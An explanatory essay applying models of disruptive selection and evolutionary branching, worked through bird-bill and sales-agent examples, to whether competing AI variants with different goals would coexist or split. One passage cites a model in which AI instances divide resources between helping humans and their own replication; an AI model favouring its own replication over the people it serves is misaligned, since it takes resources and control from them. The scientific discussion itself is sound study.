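# Disruptive selection and the splitting of AI populations: when competing variants with different goals would coexist, merge or diverge

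## The question and the ideas it rests on

Disruptive selection is natural selection that favours individuals at both ends of a trait's range over those in the middle. Under some conditions it divides one population into two or more lasting types, even without a physical barrier such as a mountain range. Biologists worked out those conditions for animals, plants and microbes, but they are also relevant to AI systems, because people, and more recently programs, copy AI systems, alter the copies and keep only some of them.

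Suppose a firm runs a thousand sales agents that all use the same language model. Every week it switches off the agents that earn least and replaces them with altered copies of those that earn most. The agents differ in what they pursue. Some push for a sale today even if it destroys most of the customer's goodwill, some give up today's sale to keep a customer for years, and many fall in between. After a few hundred weeks, nearly all the agents might pursue the same thing, they might be spread smoothly from one extreme to the other, or they might form two separate groups with hardly any agents between them. The result depends on which agents compete with each other as well as on what the market rewards.

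### Three kinds of selection

Natural selection needs variation among individuals, inheritance of that variation, and a link between the variation and how many descendants an individual leaves. The sales agents meet all three conditions. They pursue different things, an altered copy mostly pursues what its parent pursued, and the firm chooses which agents to copy by their earnings. Inheritance is the easiest condition to overlook, but without it, any gain from one week's culling would be lost in the next week's copies.

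Selection can act on a trait in different ways. In a species of seed-eating bird with bills of varying size, for example, small bills suit small seeds and large bills suit large ones. If a drought leaves mostly large seeds, birds with larger bills have more surviving young and the average bill size increases. Biologists call this directional selection. If there is a steady supply of medium seeds, birds with the smallest and largest bills do worse, so the average stays the same and the spread narrows, which is called stabilizing selection. Selection is disruptive when there are small and large seeds but few in between, because medium-billed birds handle neither well and leave the fewest young.

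Rueffler, Van Dooren and colleagues (2006), in *Disruptive selection and then what?*, distinguish two kinds of disruptive selection, only one of which increases diversity. In the other kind, something other than the birds holds the supplies of small and large seeds constant. If a population's average bill is slightly smaller than the middle size, selection then favours even smaller bills, and the population comes to specialise on small seeds and stays that way.

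### Why rarity has to pay

A calculation with two types makes the point clearer. Suppose a small-billed bird leaves 1.10 surviving offspring on average, a large-billed bird 1.05 and a medium-billed bird 0.90, regardless of how common each type is. Offspring copy the parent's bill exactly, and a cause that affects all bill sizes equally keeps the total at 1,000 birds. The population starts with 500 small-billed and 500 large-billed birds.

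Both extremes do better than the middle, so selection is disruptive by definition. But the ratio of small-billed to large-billed birds grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or almost 5 percent, in every generation. The ratio is about 105 to 1 after 100 generations and about 11,000 to 1 after 200, by which point a population of 1,000 has no large-billed birds left. The general rule, which appears in a model of competing AI lineages in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), is that a type with a higher long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers a slower-growing one by any given factor.

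If both types average exactly 1.10 offspring, they still won't coexist indefinitely. Rueffler (2012), in *Migration and the Origin of Species*, imagines two bird species that differ only in plumage, one red and one blue. Selection favors neither, so their numbers drift by chance until one goes extinct.

Now suppose the birds deplete their own food supply, and *p* is the share of small-billed birds. A small-billed bird leaves 1.20 − 0.20*p* offspring, because the more small-billed birds there are, the fewer small seeds each one finds. A large-billed bird leaves 1.15 − 0.20(1 − *p*), for the same reason. When the two types are equally common, they leave 1.10 and 1.05 offspring per bird, as before.

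| Share of small-billed birds | Offspring per small-billed bird | Offspring per large-billed bird | Type that gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.198 | 0.952 | small-billed |
| 50% | 1.100 | 1.050 | small-billed |
| 62.5% | 1.075 | 1.075 | neither |
| 99% | 1.002 | 1.148 | large-billed |

Small-billed birds still have an advantage at equal numbers, but it shrinks as they multiply and disappears when they reach 62.5 percent. If the population moves away from that point in either direction, it returns. Medium-billed birds, still at 0.90, do worst throughout. The small-billed and large-billed types show negative frequency dependence, which means that each does better when it is rare and worse when it is common. This protects both from extinction and produces a stable polymorphism, in which distinct types persist together and recover after a disturbance. Without negative frequency dependence,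 disruptive selection removes the medium type and then one of the extreme types.

Negative frequency dependence can also bring a population to the middle. Rueffler and colleagues describe a habitat whose seeds range continuously from very small to very large, with medium seeds the most plentiful. Birds there first evolve towards medium bills to eat those seeds. Once most birds have medium bills, they deplete the medium seeds, and birds with slightly smaller or larger bills face less competition and eat better. Selection then becomes disruptive at the bill size it had favoured, even though seed abundance has a single smooth peak. Whether this happens depends on how wide the range of food is compared with how far apart two birds can be along that range and still compete.

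Even then, a split into two groups is only one possible response. Rueffler and colleagues note that a continuous range of inherited types can relieve the pressure just as well, with each type using its own part of the food supply. They cite a list of 16 field studies that report inherited specialisation of individuals within a population. Another possible response is plasticity, where members of a single type behave differently in different circumstances.

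### Coexistence, branching, speciation and separation

People often use "splitting" for things that need different explanations. Coexistence means only that two types persist side by side, wherever they came from. For example, a second bird species that flies in from the next valley and eats the large seeds coexists with the residents, though no population has split.

Branching describes how two types arise as well as how they persist. When a clonal lineage branches, each offspring being a copy of a single parent, it first evolves towards a trait value where selection becomes disruptive. It then splits into two types that each have an advantage when rare, and these move further apart. The sales agents would branch if they began with one intermediate aim and ended as separate groups of hard sellers and patient sellers. The groups would need no barrier to interbreeding, because an altered copy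 has only one parent and resembles it.

Sexual organisms face an extra obstacle to splitting. Rueffler uses the biologist Ernst Mayr's definition of a species as a group of organisms that can interbreed, so speciation requires barriers to interbreeding. If small-billed birds pair with large-billed ones, many of their young have medium bills and the two groups blur into one. A split needs assortative mating, in which like tends to mate with like. The genes for bill size must also stay together with the genes for mate preference, even though recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring, keeps shuffling them.

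Geographic separation avoids that obstacle and doesn't require disruptive selection. If a glacier divides a bird population, the halves adapt to different seeds or drift apart in song or colour by chance, and given enough time they become unable or unwilling to interbreed. Rueffler places the possibilities on a scale by *m*, the proportion of individuals that two subpopulations exchange in each generation. The scale runs from *m* = 0, where separation is complete, to *m* = 1/2, where an individual is equally likely to live in either place and the two subpopulations are effectively one. Biologists call a split at *m* = 1/2 sympatric speciation. Most real cases presumably lie between these values.

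For decades, many biologists doubted that new species arose at the far end of this scale. Mayr argued in 1942 that gene flow, the movement of inherited material between populations, would even out any differences that began to form. Evidence was also scarce, because proving a sympatric split requires showing that two species never lived apart in their history. Rueffler reports that by 2012 biologists widely accepted that such splits can happen but still disagreed about how often.

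The distinction matters for AI because writers already borrow the biological vocabulary. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "speciation" for national AI models that diverge because countries differ in language, data protection law and strategic priorities, and it explicitly compares this to geographic isolation. Such models could diverge without competing with each other, so this is a different claim from saying that competition would make agents in a single market diverge.

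### What counts as a variant, a generation and a goal in AI

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds, are the most literal candidate for an inherited trait. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model copying its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because exact copies introduce no variation. Hintze also built small models that write a program to train their offspring. Most of the errors they made while writing were fatal. In a trivial case of inherited variation, however, one harmless error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment and passed to all 20 of the mutant's children.

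Outside the laboratory, variation comes mostly from developers who fine-tune a model by training it further on new examples. According to Gilestro's *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the public repository Hugging Face held more than three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a few ancestors. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and merging combines the weights of several models. Gilestro compares merging to sexual reproduction and retraining on a single parent's output to asexual reproduction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees in the same repository and found that traits such as language, licence and task often stay the same from parent to child. When these traits do change, they mostly change in a consistent direction, unlike the undirected mutations in the textbook model of evolution.

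In a third kind of inheritance, agents pass on their prompts, much as organisms pass on genomes, while the model's weights stay the same. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents ran on one unchanging model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. This setup is also the closest match to the imaginary sales agents.

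The definitions of population and generation depend on which of these settings one studies. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats a finished model, with its weights frozen for use, as the organism and all existing models and variants as the population. The millions of small adjustments within one training run then count as the growth of an individual, not as evolution. Lo and Zhao define an individual as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model comprises several individuals. They define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts roughly three months to a year. For agents with inherited prompts, a generation can be as short as the time between two replacements. In all of these settings, a variant is a group of models or agents with the same value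 of the trait in question, and a lineage is a variant together with its copies and modified copies.

An agent's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. An agent may fail to reach something because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and two agents with different goals may act alike as long as the same behaviour serves both goals. In their own tests, they asked a language model to walk through a maze to a target square, and some mazes also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards it. It is unclear whether getting the key was one of the model's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the view that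 no objective measure could settle such a question, and that attributing a goal to a system shows only how well some formal model fits it.

To study splitting, it is enough to define a goal as the outcome that a variant's behaviour reliably promotes across the situations it meets. A goal is heritable if copies and modified copies tend to promote the same outcome. Customers, rivals and developers respond to what an agent does, so behaviour is the part of a goal that selection can act on. A drawback is that two variants with different hidden aims count as one until some situation makes them behave differently. A sales agent that turns pushy only because one customer asks for a quick deal has not changed its goal in this sense, because the change does not pass to its copies.

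*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) comes close to a worked case. In its simulation, each farming agent has a short written constitution, which it revises every round and which new farms inherit. One principle requires the agent to return at least half of its beer to humans. The share an agent returns can lie anywhere between zero and one, so it is a graded trait of the kind that can in principle branch. Lo and Zhao also use a graded trait, the probability that an AI instance spends resources on helping humans instead of on its own replication. In their basic model, one value is best, so one type wins. If that type mixes both behaviours, an observer who counted behaviours would see two kinds of agent even though they belong to a single variant.

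AI lineages also differ from birds in how they change, because what a model learns in use can be passed on to its successors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this Lamarckian evolution, after the early theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. They distinguish it from agent-directed evolution, in which a system generates and tests variants of itself. Whether selection among AI systems should be called Darwinian is still disputed.

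No published study appears to apply the branching model to the goals of AI systems. Existing models of AI selection mostly leave out its main ingredient, frequency dependence, which means that a variant's success depends on how common it is. Dalla Riva assumes this dependence away and lists a strong form of it among the things that would invalidate the analysis. Chassang includes it, but in one important case it works against a split, because agents that share with humans and refuse to trade with anyone less strict do badly once they are in the minority. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names frequency-dependent selection as an idea from biology that theorists could apply to AI agents, but does not apply it. Any claim that AI populations would split by goal is therefore an inference that combines separate literatures. It also assumes that agents pursuing similar things compete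 hardest with one another, which has to be checked case by case.

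## The basic model: clones competing for one range of resources

Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999), in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*, worked out exactly when a population of birds concentrated on medium-sized seeds splits into two types. A population of clones splits if competition between two birds falls faster with the difference in their bill sizes than the food supply falls with distance from the medium seed size.

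The same ingredients appear in an older model of how wide a range of food one species comes to use, which the ecologist Joan Roughgarden published in 1972 and tested on *Anolis* lizards. Small lizards eat small prey such as ants and large ones eat caterpillars and flies, so a lizard's body size determines its position on the range of food, much as bill size does for a bird. In *Revisiting Roughgarden 1972*, an interview with Sridhar (2020), Roughgarden said readers should take from the paper that carrying capacity depends on a type's position on the range of food and that competition depends on the distance between two types.

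### Two curves

Let *x* stand for bill size, and x0 for the medium size that suits the most plentiful seeds. In the model, birds that all share one bill size grow logistically:

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K(x))

N is the number of birds and *r* is the growth rate per bird when food is plentiful. A small population grows almost exponentially. Growth slows as the birds use up their seeds, and it stops when N reaches the carrying capacity K(x), the number of birds of size *x* that the habitat supports when no other type is present. Dieckmann and Doebeli make K(x) a Gaussian, or bell curve, with height K0 and width σK:

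K(x) = K0 · exp(−(x − x0)² / 2σK²)

If x0 = 0, K0 = 500 and σK = 1, the habitat supports 500 birds with medium bills, 478 birds whose bills are 0.3 units from medium, or 303 birds whose bills are 1 unit from medium.

The competition function C is also a bell curve, with width σC:

C(x − y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σC²)

Birds with identical bills compete at full strength, so C = 1. If σC = 0.4, a bird whose bill differs by 0.3 units counts as about three quarters of a competitor, and one whose bill differs by a full unit counts as 4 percent of one. If σC = 1.5, the same two birds count as 98 and 80 percent. When several types share the habitat, the N inside the bracket of the growth equation becomes a weighted total, with each competitor weighted by C according to its distance from *x*.

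Offspring copy their single parent exactly, apart from occasional mutations. Dieckmann and Doebeli also built a sexual version, in which interbreeding obstructs the split.

### The growth rate of a rare mutant

Suppose birds of size *x* have filled the habitat up to K(x), and one mutant of size *y* hatches among them. The mutant has no others of its own kind to compete with. It faces K(x) residents, each weighted by C(x − y), and the habitat could support K(y) birds like it. Putting these quantities into the logistic equation gives the mutant's growth rate:

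s(y, x) = r · [1 − C(x − y) · K(x) / K(y)]

This is its invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare new type among established ones. A mutant can spread if its invasion fitness is positive and dies out if it is negative. If *y* equals *x*, invasion fitness is zero, because the resident population has stopped growing.

Even a favoured mutant often dies out by chance while it has few descendants. *Polymorphic evolution sequence and evolutionary branching* (Champagnat and Méléard, 2018) gives its chance of avoiding this in a large population as its invasion fitness divided by its birth rate. The birth rate here is *r*, so a mutant with an invasion fitness of 0.03*r* has about a 3 percent chance.

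If residents have small bills, at x = −0.5, and σC = 0.4, a mutant at −0.45, slightly nearer the medium size, has an invasion fitness of +0.031r. A mutant at −0.55 has an invasion fitness of −0.019r and disappears. Once the −0.45 type has taken over, the population is one small step closer to the peak, and the old type cannot come back because its own invasion fitness is −0.016r.

The slope of s(y, x) at y = x gives the direction of every such step. Doebeli and Dieckmann (2000), in *Evolutionary Branching and Sympatric Speciation Caused by Different Types of Ecological Interactions*, call it the selection gradient. For these two curves it equals r · K′(x)/K(x), or

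−r · (x − x0) / σK²

This is positive below x0 and negative above it, so the population evolves toward the resource peak from either side. It does not depend on the width of competition, because the bell curve of competition is flat at its top and a mutant that barely differs from the residents escapes almost none of their competition. The resource supply alone therefore sets the direction of evolution.

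### When the peak becomes a branching point

At x0 the slope is zero, so the next thing to check is how invasion fitness curves. With the residents at the peak, the formula simplifies to

s(y, x0) = r · [1 − exp(−½ · (y − x0)² · (1/σC² − 1/σK²))]

and its curvature (the second derivative with respect to *y*) at the peak is

r · (1/σC² − 1/σK²)

A mutant that leaves the peak has less food and fewer effective competitors. If σC is smaller than σK, the curvature is positive and the relief from competition outweighs the loss of food. The residents are then at a fitness minimum, and birds with slightly smaller or slightly larger bills do better than they do. If σC is larger than σK, the loss of food outweighs the relief, and all mutants fail. If the widths are equal, the two effects cancel for every mutant. The peak is therefore a branching point exactly when σC < σK. A branching point is a trait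 value that evolution leads towards and at which selection then becomes disruptive.

For example, the habitat could support 478 birds of a mutant type at 0.3. With σC = 0.4, the 500 residents compete with the mutant as strongly as 377 birds of its own kind would, so its growth rate is r · (1 − 377/478), or about +0.21r. With σC = 1.5, the residents compete as strongly as 490 birds of its kind, more than the habitat could support, so its growth rate is about −0.025r.

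This result also holds when larger individuals tend to have a competitive advantage over smaller ones, a case that Doebeli and Dieckmann also analysed. With an asymmetry of β, the population evolves to x0 + βσK² instead of x0, but the curvature there is the same, so the condition for branching is too. In their simulated example, β was 1.5, σK was 1, the width of competition was 0.65 and K0 was 1,000. This put the branching point at 1.5, where the carrying capacity is only about 325. Competition had moved the population far from its most plentiful food before it split, and the branch of larger individuals ended up with fewer members than the other. Doebeli and Dieckmann also found branching in models of mutualism and of predators and prey.

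### Convergence, resistance to invasion and mutual invasibility

The calculation separates whether evolution leads to a trait value from whether a population already at that value can keep mutants out. *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) turned this distinction into a general classification of the points where the selection gradient is zero. The classification applies to any model with an invasion fitness and a single graded trait.

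Their tests use only two numbers, both curvatures of s(y, x). The curvature is *a* when the resident's trait varies and *b* when the mutant's trait varies, with the other trait held fixed in each case. In the bird model, *a* is r(1/σC² + 1/σK²) and *b* is r(1/σC² − 1/σK²).

| Property of the point | Test | Value in the bird model | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence: evolution leads to it | a − b > 0 | 2r/σK² | always |
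| Mutual invasibility: two nearby types can each spread when rare | a + b > 0 | 2r/σC² | always |
| Resistance to invasion: no nearby mutant can spread | b < 0 | r(1/σC² − 1/σK²) | only if σC > σK |

A fourth test, a > 0, is whether the type at the point could invade its neighbours, and in the bird model it always can. The tests allow eight combinations. In some, evolution leads away from the point, so a population never settles there. In others, evolution leads to the point and stops there because neighbouring types cannot invade. At a branching point, evolution leads to the point but neighbouring types can invade.

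Mutual invasibility holds in the bird model even when the population does not branch, so coexistence of two similar types is no sign of a coming split. Consider birds at −0.1 and +0.1. The habitat supports equally many of each, and each type partly escapes the other's competition, so either one spreads when rare. This is true for σC = 0.4 and for σC = 1.5. The two cases differ in which mutants can join them:

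- With σC = 1.5, a mutant at 0, between the residents, grows at 0.003r, while one at 0.15, outside them, declines at a similar rate. The pair closes up again and eventually becomes one type.
- With σC = 0.4, the mutant at 0 declines at 0.025r and the mutant at 0.15 grows at 0.030r. The pair moves apart.

When a mutant invades from outside the range between the two residents, the resident nearest to it dies out. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation*, using a graph of invasion fitness against the mutant's trait. Every established type must have a fitness of exactly zero. Near a branching point the graph is close to a parabola, which can cross zero at most twice, so only two types can coexist. The type now in the middle has negative fitness and disappears. The invader at +0.15 therefore replaces the type at +0.1, which widens the gap between the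 two remaining types, and the next successful mutation widens it again.

None of this can happen if the birds affect one another through only one quantity, such as the supply of a single kind of seed. In that case only the type that can live on the smallest supply persists, as Geritz and colleagues point out in the 1998 paper. Branching needs at least two such quantities, and their levels must depend on how common each type is. In the bird model, the supplies of seeds of different sizes meet this requirement.

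### After the first split

The two new types move apart until the food peak holds them back as strongly as competition drives them outwards. Suppose they sit symmetrically at +x and −x. Each bird competes fully with its own type and at strength C(2x) with the other, so each type numbers K(x)/(1 + C(2x)). Boettiger, Dushoff and Weitz (2010), in *Fluctuation Domains in Adaptive Evolution*, work out the selection gradient for such a pair. Setting it to zero gives

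x = σC · √(½ · ln(2σK²/σC² − 1))

For σK = 1 and σC = 0.4, the pair settles at about ±0.44, with about 417 members of each type. The habitat holds 834 birds, up from 500 when all of them had medium bills, because the two types eat largely different seeds.

Evolution had not finished at the original peak, even though the gradient there was zero, and the same is true of the pair. The curvature of invasion fitness at each member is about +3.0*r*, so each again sits at a fitness minimum. The table gives the growth rate of a rare mutant in three resident populations, in multiples of *r* and with σK = 1.

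| Mutant's bill size | All residents at 0, σC = 1.5 | All residents at 0, σC = 0.4 | Residents at −0.44 and +0.44, σC = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.025 | +0.21 | +0.02 |
| 0.44 | −0.06 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.11 | +0.61 | +0.04 |
| 1.0 | −0.32 | +0.93 | +0.48 |

In the last column, every mutant that differs from the residents can invade, so the population will not settle at two types. Even the medium-billed bird, which did worse than its neighbours just after the split, can return, because the residents' bills are now far enough from medium to leave medium seeds underused.

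Boettiger and colleagues call such a pair a stable dimorphism, but it is stable only in the sense that two types forced to mirror each other, the case they analyse, would evolve towards it. In their example, where σK² = 2 and σC² = 1, the curvature at the two types is smaller, about +0.09r, but still positive. With two Gaussian curves, it is positive for any σC below σK.

Roughgarden said in the interview with Sridhar that an asexual species can spread out over all the niches in its environment once it is old enough to have gathered the necessary mutations, and that this is the likely outcome. Later critics have argued that the clusters in this Gaussian version are only a temporary stage on the way to that outcome.

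The shape of the food supply matters. In the 2004 chapter, Geritz and colleagues keep the Gaussian competition function but replace the bell curve for K(x) with a parabola, 1 − x², which falls to zero at −1 and +1. The peak is then a branching point if σC is below about 0.71, but this condition predicts only the first split, not the final number of types. With σC = 0.5, the population splits once, into two types at about ±0.34. The curvature there is about −0.4r, so neighbouring variants cannot invade either type. With σC = 0.35, the curvature at the corresponding pair is about +1.8r, and the simulated population branches a second time.

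Separate habitats can also fix that number. Geritz and colleagues illustrate their 1998 classification with three equally large patches, each with its own best trait value. Young individuals scatter over the patches at random and survive according to how well their trait suits the patch. There can be no more lasting types than patches, and the number that evolves depends on the distance between neighbouring optima, measured in widths of the survival curve. Below 1.22, one generalist uses all three patches. Between 1.22 and 2.10, evolution leads to two types that share the middle patch. Above 2.10, one of the two types branches again, and each patch ends up with its own specialist.

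### The simulation and the assumptions behind the algebra

Dieckmann and Doebeli checked the formula with a simulation that tracked every individual. They set r = 1, K0 = 500, σK = 1 and σC = 0.4. Individuals gave birth at the constant rate r and died faster the more competition they faced relative to K(x). In one birth out of a thousand, the offspring's trait differed from its parent's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/20. The population evolved to x0, where selection changed from directional to disruptive and the population split into two clusters.

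The algebra itself relies on assumptions that the simulation relaxes:

- **Mutations are rare, and the ecology settles between them.** Each mutant meets a population that has already reached its equilibrium. This is what allows the formula for invasion fitness to use K(x) as the number of residents.
- **Mutations are small.** A mutant closely resembles its parent, so the slope and curvature of invasion fitness near the residents are enough to predict what happens.

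Champagnat and Méléard proved that the branching criterion is correct under such conditions, for large populations with rare mutations, in the limit where mutations become very small. The average wait for a new mutant must be much longer than an invasion takes, and that time grows with the logarithm of population size. But the wait must also be short enough that a mutant appears before chance fluctuations carry the population away from its equilibrium.

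The 1999 simulation is far from the first of these limits. With 500 individuals and one mutation per thousand births, a new mutant appears about every two time units, which is less than the logarithm of 500, about 6. The mutant at −0.45 in the earlier example needs about 22 time units to double in number, and roughly ten more mutants appear in the meantime. The population still branched. Geritz and colleagues report similar results from their own simulations, where new mutants often arrived before the population had settled and larger mutations made little difference. The condition σC < σK can therefore predict branching even when the assumptions behind its proof are not met. However, mutation was infrequent in both sets of simulations, while the firm with the thousand sales agents alters every copy it makes.

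The size of mutations can matter more. Geritz and colleagues note that if the steps were infinitely small, the population would approach the branching point forever without splitting, because two types can coexist only within a zone around that point, and the zone shrinks as the steps get smaller. Large steps can also lead to outcomes that small ones never reach. In the three-patch model, a set of three specialists can already resist invasion by nearby mutants when the distance between optima is 1.93, but a population that starts with one type and changes by small steps stops at two types for distances up to 2.10.

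## Whether the split lasts

After the two bird types had settled at ±0.44, every other bill size could still invade, so the population had not finished evolving. *Speciation Through Competition* (Polechová and Barton, 2005) concludes that the two clusters in Dieckmann and Doebeli's clonal simulation are temporary. When the food supply and the competition function are both bell curves, new types keep filling the gaps until the birds form one continuous spread. Every bill size then does equally well, so the disruptive selection that caused the split is gone.

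If this were true of all such populations, competition among clones would produce variety but no lasting groups. The firm with a thousand sales agents would end up with agents ranging smoothly from the pushiest to the most patient.

### The end state with two bell curves

Evolution stops once no type can grow, whether it is common, rare or absent. In the bird model this requires the total competition at every bill size *x* to equal K(x). That total is a blurred copy of the population's own distribution, because each bird also competes with birds of neighbouring bill sizes, over a width of σC. When one bell curve blurs another, their variances add. The variance of the population plus σC² must therefore equal σK², which gives

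variance of bill size = σK² − σC²

Roughgarden derived this result in 1972. With σK = 1 and the σC of 0.4 from the earlier examples, the variance is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and the standard deviation is about 0.92, so the birds spread almost as widely as their food. The habitat then holds K0 · σK/σC = 1,250 birds, compared with 834 for the pair at ±0.44. If σC is larger than σK, the formula gives a negative variance, which is impossible, and a single type takes over.

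Selection becomes weak long before the spread is complete. If distinct types were spaced 0.6 units apart in a row, with numbers that followed the final bell curve, a mutant anywhere along the row would grow or decline at a rate of no more than about 0.0013r. With r = 1, the fastest-growing mutant would take more than 500 time units to double in number, compared with about three for a mutant at 0.3 when all the residents had medium bills.

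Polechová and Barton therefore expect the last stages to be extremely slow if mutations are small and rare, so a population can remain a few distinct types for a long time before it becomes a continuous spread. Larger mutations fill the gaps sooner because they can produce intermediate types directly. The gaps would probably also fill sooner at a firm that rewrites its agents' prompts freely, as long as some of the rewrites produce agents with intermediate goals.

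### Limits that keep the gaps open

Polechová and Barton also found two changes to the model that make clusters last. The first is a limit on the trait. Bills could take any size in the calculation above, but now no bird's bill can differ from the medium size by more than a fixed amount, the half-range. With σK = 1 and σC² = 0.16, the population ends as two types, one at each limit, if the half-range is below about 0.39, and as three types if it is between about 0.39 and 0.69. As the range widens further, the number of types grows and the population approaches the continuous spread again.

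The earlier pair at ±0.44 helps to explain the first threshold, because those two types were far enough apart for medium-billed birds to return. With a limit of 0.35, the types cannot move that far apart. Each type then has about 387 members, and a medium-billed mutant faces as much competition as it would from 527 birds of its own kind. The habitat supports only 500 such birds, so the mutant declines at about 0.055r, and all the other intermediates decline too. The two types would still gain by moving further apart, so selection stays disruptive for as long as the limit holds. Polechová and Barton attribute the splits in Dieckmann and Doebeli's sexual simulations to a limit of this kind, at ±0.5.

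Some traits of AI agents have such limits by definition, including the share of beer that Chassang's farming agents return to humans. Whether these limits would keep two groups apart depends on how far the limits are from the best value, relative to the widths of K and C. No published study appears to have measured those widths for AI agents.

The second change concerns how selection acts against extreme types. In Dieckmann and Doebeli's equation, a bird far from the resource peak suffers only through competition, and in a nearly empty habitat all bill sizes grow at the same rate *r*. Polechová and Barton also tried a fixed penalty that applies however few birds there are:

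growth rate = r · [1 − (total competition)/K0 − (x − x0)²/2σK²]

A bird more than about 1.41σK from the peak now declines even in an empty habitat. A smooth population that balanced this penalty exactly at every bill size would need negative numbers of birds at the extremes, so the population ends as a few separate types instead. With σK = 1, the outcome depends on σC²:

| σC² | Lasting types |
|---|---|
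| above 1 | one |
| 0.41 to 1 | two |
| 0.24 to 0.41 | three |
| below 0.24 | four or more |

At σC² = 0.7, for example, the two types sit at about ±0.4 and no mutant can invade. Geritz and colleagues used a parabolic food supply, which leads to the same end states in different units. Their two examples correspond to σC² values of 0.5 and about 0.245 in the table.

Polechová and Barton do not think these lasting types are enough to support the wider theory of speciation, because a few types can match the food supply so closely that the remaining selection is too weak to build a barrier to interbreeding. This objection is weaker for clones, which need no such barrier. For clones to stay split, intermediates only have to decline faster than copying errors replace them.

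### Why the continuum is fragile

Polechová and Barton accept that the pair of bell curves is a special case and that other shapes almost never end in a continuous spread. Gyllenberg and Meszéna (2005), in *On the impossibility of coexistence of infinitely many strategies*, proved a general version of this. Under broad conditions, any model in which infinitely many types coexist at equilibrium is structurally unstable, which means that an arbitrarily small change to the types' growth rates can destroy that coexistence.

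The cause is the same blurring that produced the formula for the variance. Competition at one bill size is an average over neighbouring sizes, so it cannot follow fine detail in the food supply. Suppose the bell curve K(x) had a slight ripple on top, with a height of 5 birds in 500, that repeated every 0.8 units. For competition to match this ripple, the density of birds would have to vary about 140 times as much, by nearly 700 birds per unit of bill size in each direction. The smooth spread has only about 540 birds per unit at its densest point, so a match would require negative numbers of birds at some bill sizes, and some types must disappear. If the ripple repeats every 0.4 units, a height of three parts in a billion is enough to eliminate some types.

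No real food supply is that smooth, so a perfect continuum is not a realistic end state. But the proof does not show how quickly gaps open or how wide they become. A 1 percent ripple in the food supply changes growth rates by only about 0.01r, and chance can easily hide the effect of much smaller ripples. The proof therefore rules out Polechová and Barton's smooth end state but is compatible with their claim that selection becomes weak.

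In *Continuous coexistence or limiting similarity?*, Barabás, Pigolotti and colleagues (2012) reviewed this dispute and distinguished two properties that people easily confuse. Coexistence is dynamically stable if the number of each type returns to its old value after a disturbance. It is structurally robust if it also survives a change in conditions, such as a drop in the supply of one food. The Gaussian continuum is dynamically stable, though only weakly against fine-grained disturbances, but it is not structurally robust.

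Even with only two types, the bird model allows coexistence only if the ratio of their carrying capacities lies between C and 1/C, where C is the strength of competition between them. With σC = 0.4, types 0.47 units apart compete at half strength, so they coexist even if the habitat supports almost twice as many of one as of the other. At 0.18 units apart, their carrying capacities can differ by at most about 11 percent, and at 0.06 units by about 1 percent. In *Competitive Exclusion and Limiting Similarity*, Meszéna, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2005) analysed how this range shrinks as types become more similar, without assuming a particular model. Barabás and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed minimum distance between coexisting types, but that coexistence becomes very unlikely when the distance is small compared with the width of competition. In a habitat that changes from year to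 year, near-identical types therefore tend to disappear, leaving well-separated ones.

### The shape of the competition function

The shape of the competition function can open much wider gaps, even when every bill size has the same amount of food. Suppose a population spread evenly over all bill sizes loses birds in some narrow bands and gains the same number in the bands between. If birds in the crowded bands now face more competition than birds in the thinned bands, the crowded bands shrink, the thinned ones recover, and the even spread returns. A competition function is called positive definite when it evens out every such pattern, whatever the width of the bands. If, at some width, birds in the thinned bands face more competition, those bands empty completely and clusters form.

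Clusters can form when the competition function is flat-topped, meaning that competition stays close to full strength over some distance and then drops sharply. A bird halfway between two clusters can then compete strongly with both, while a bird inside a cluster competes almost entirely with its own cluster. Leimar, Sasaki and colleagues (2013), in *Limiting similarity, species packing, and the shape of competition kernels*, simulated communities with the flat-topped function exp(−x⁴), adding new types at random positions over a long period. The survivors formed clusters about 1.37 units apart, each with a single type. With the bell curve exp(−x²), no clusters formed and there was no limit to how closely types could pack.

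The next table compares competition at the two positions for a long row of equal clusters 1.37 units apart. A value of 1 is the competition one cluster exerts on its own members.

| Competition function | Inside a cluster | Halfway between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-topped, exp(−x⁴) | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| Bell curve, exp(−x²) | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Pointed, exp(−2\|x\|) | 1.14 | 0.54 |

With the flat-topped function, an intermediate faces about 50 percent more competition than a cluster member. With the pointed function, it faces less than half as much as a cluster member, so intermediates soon fill the gap. With the bell curve, it also faces less competition, but only by about 2 percent.

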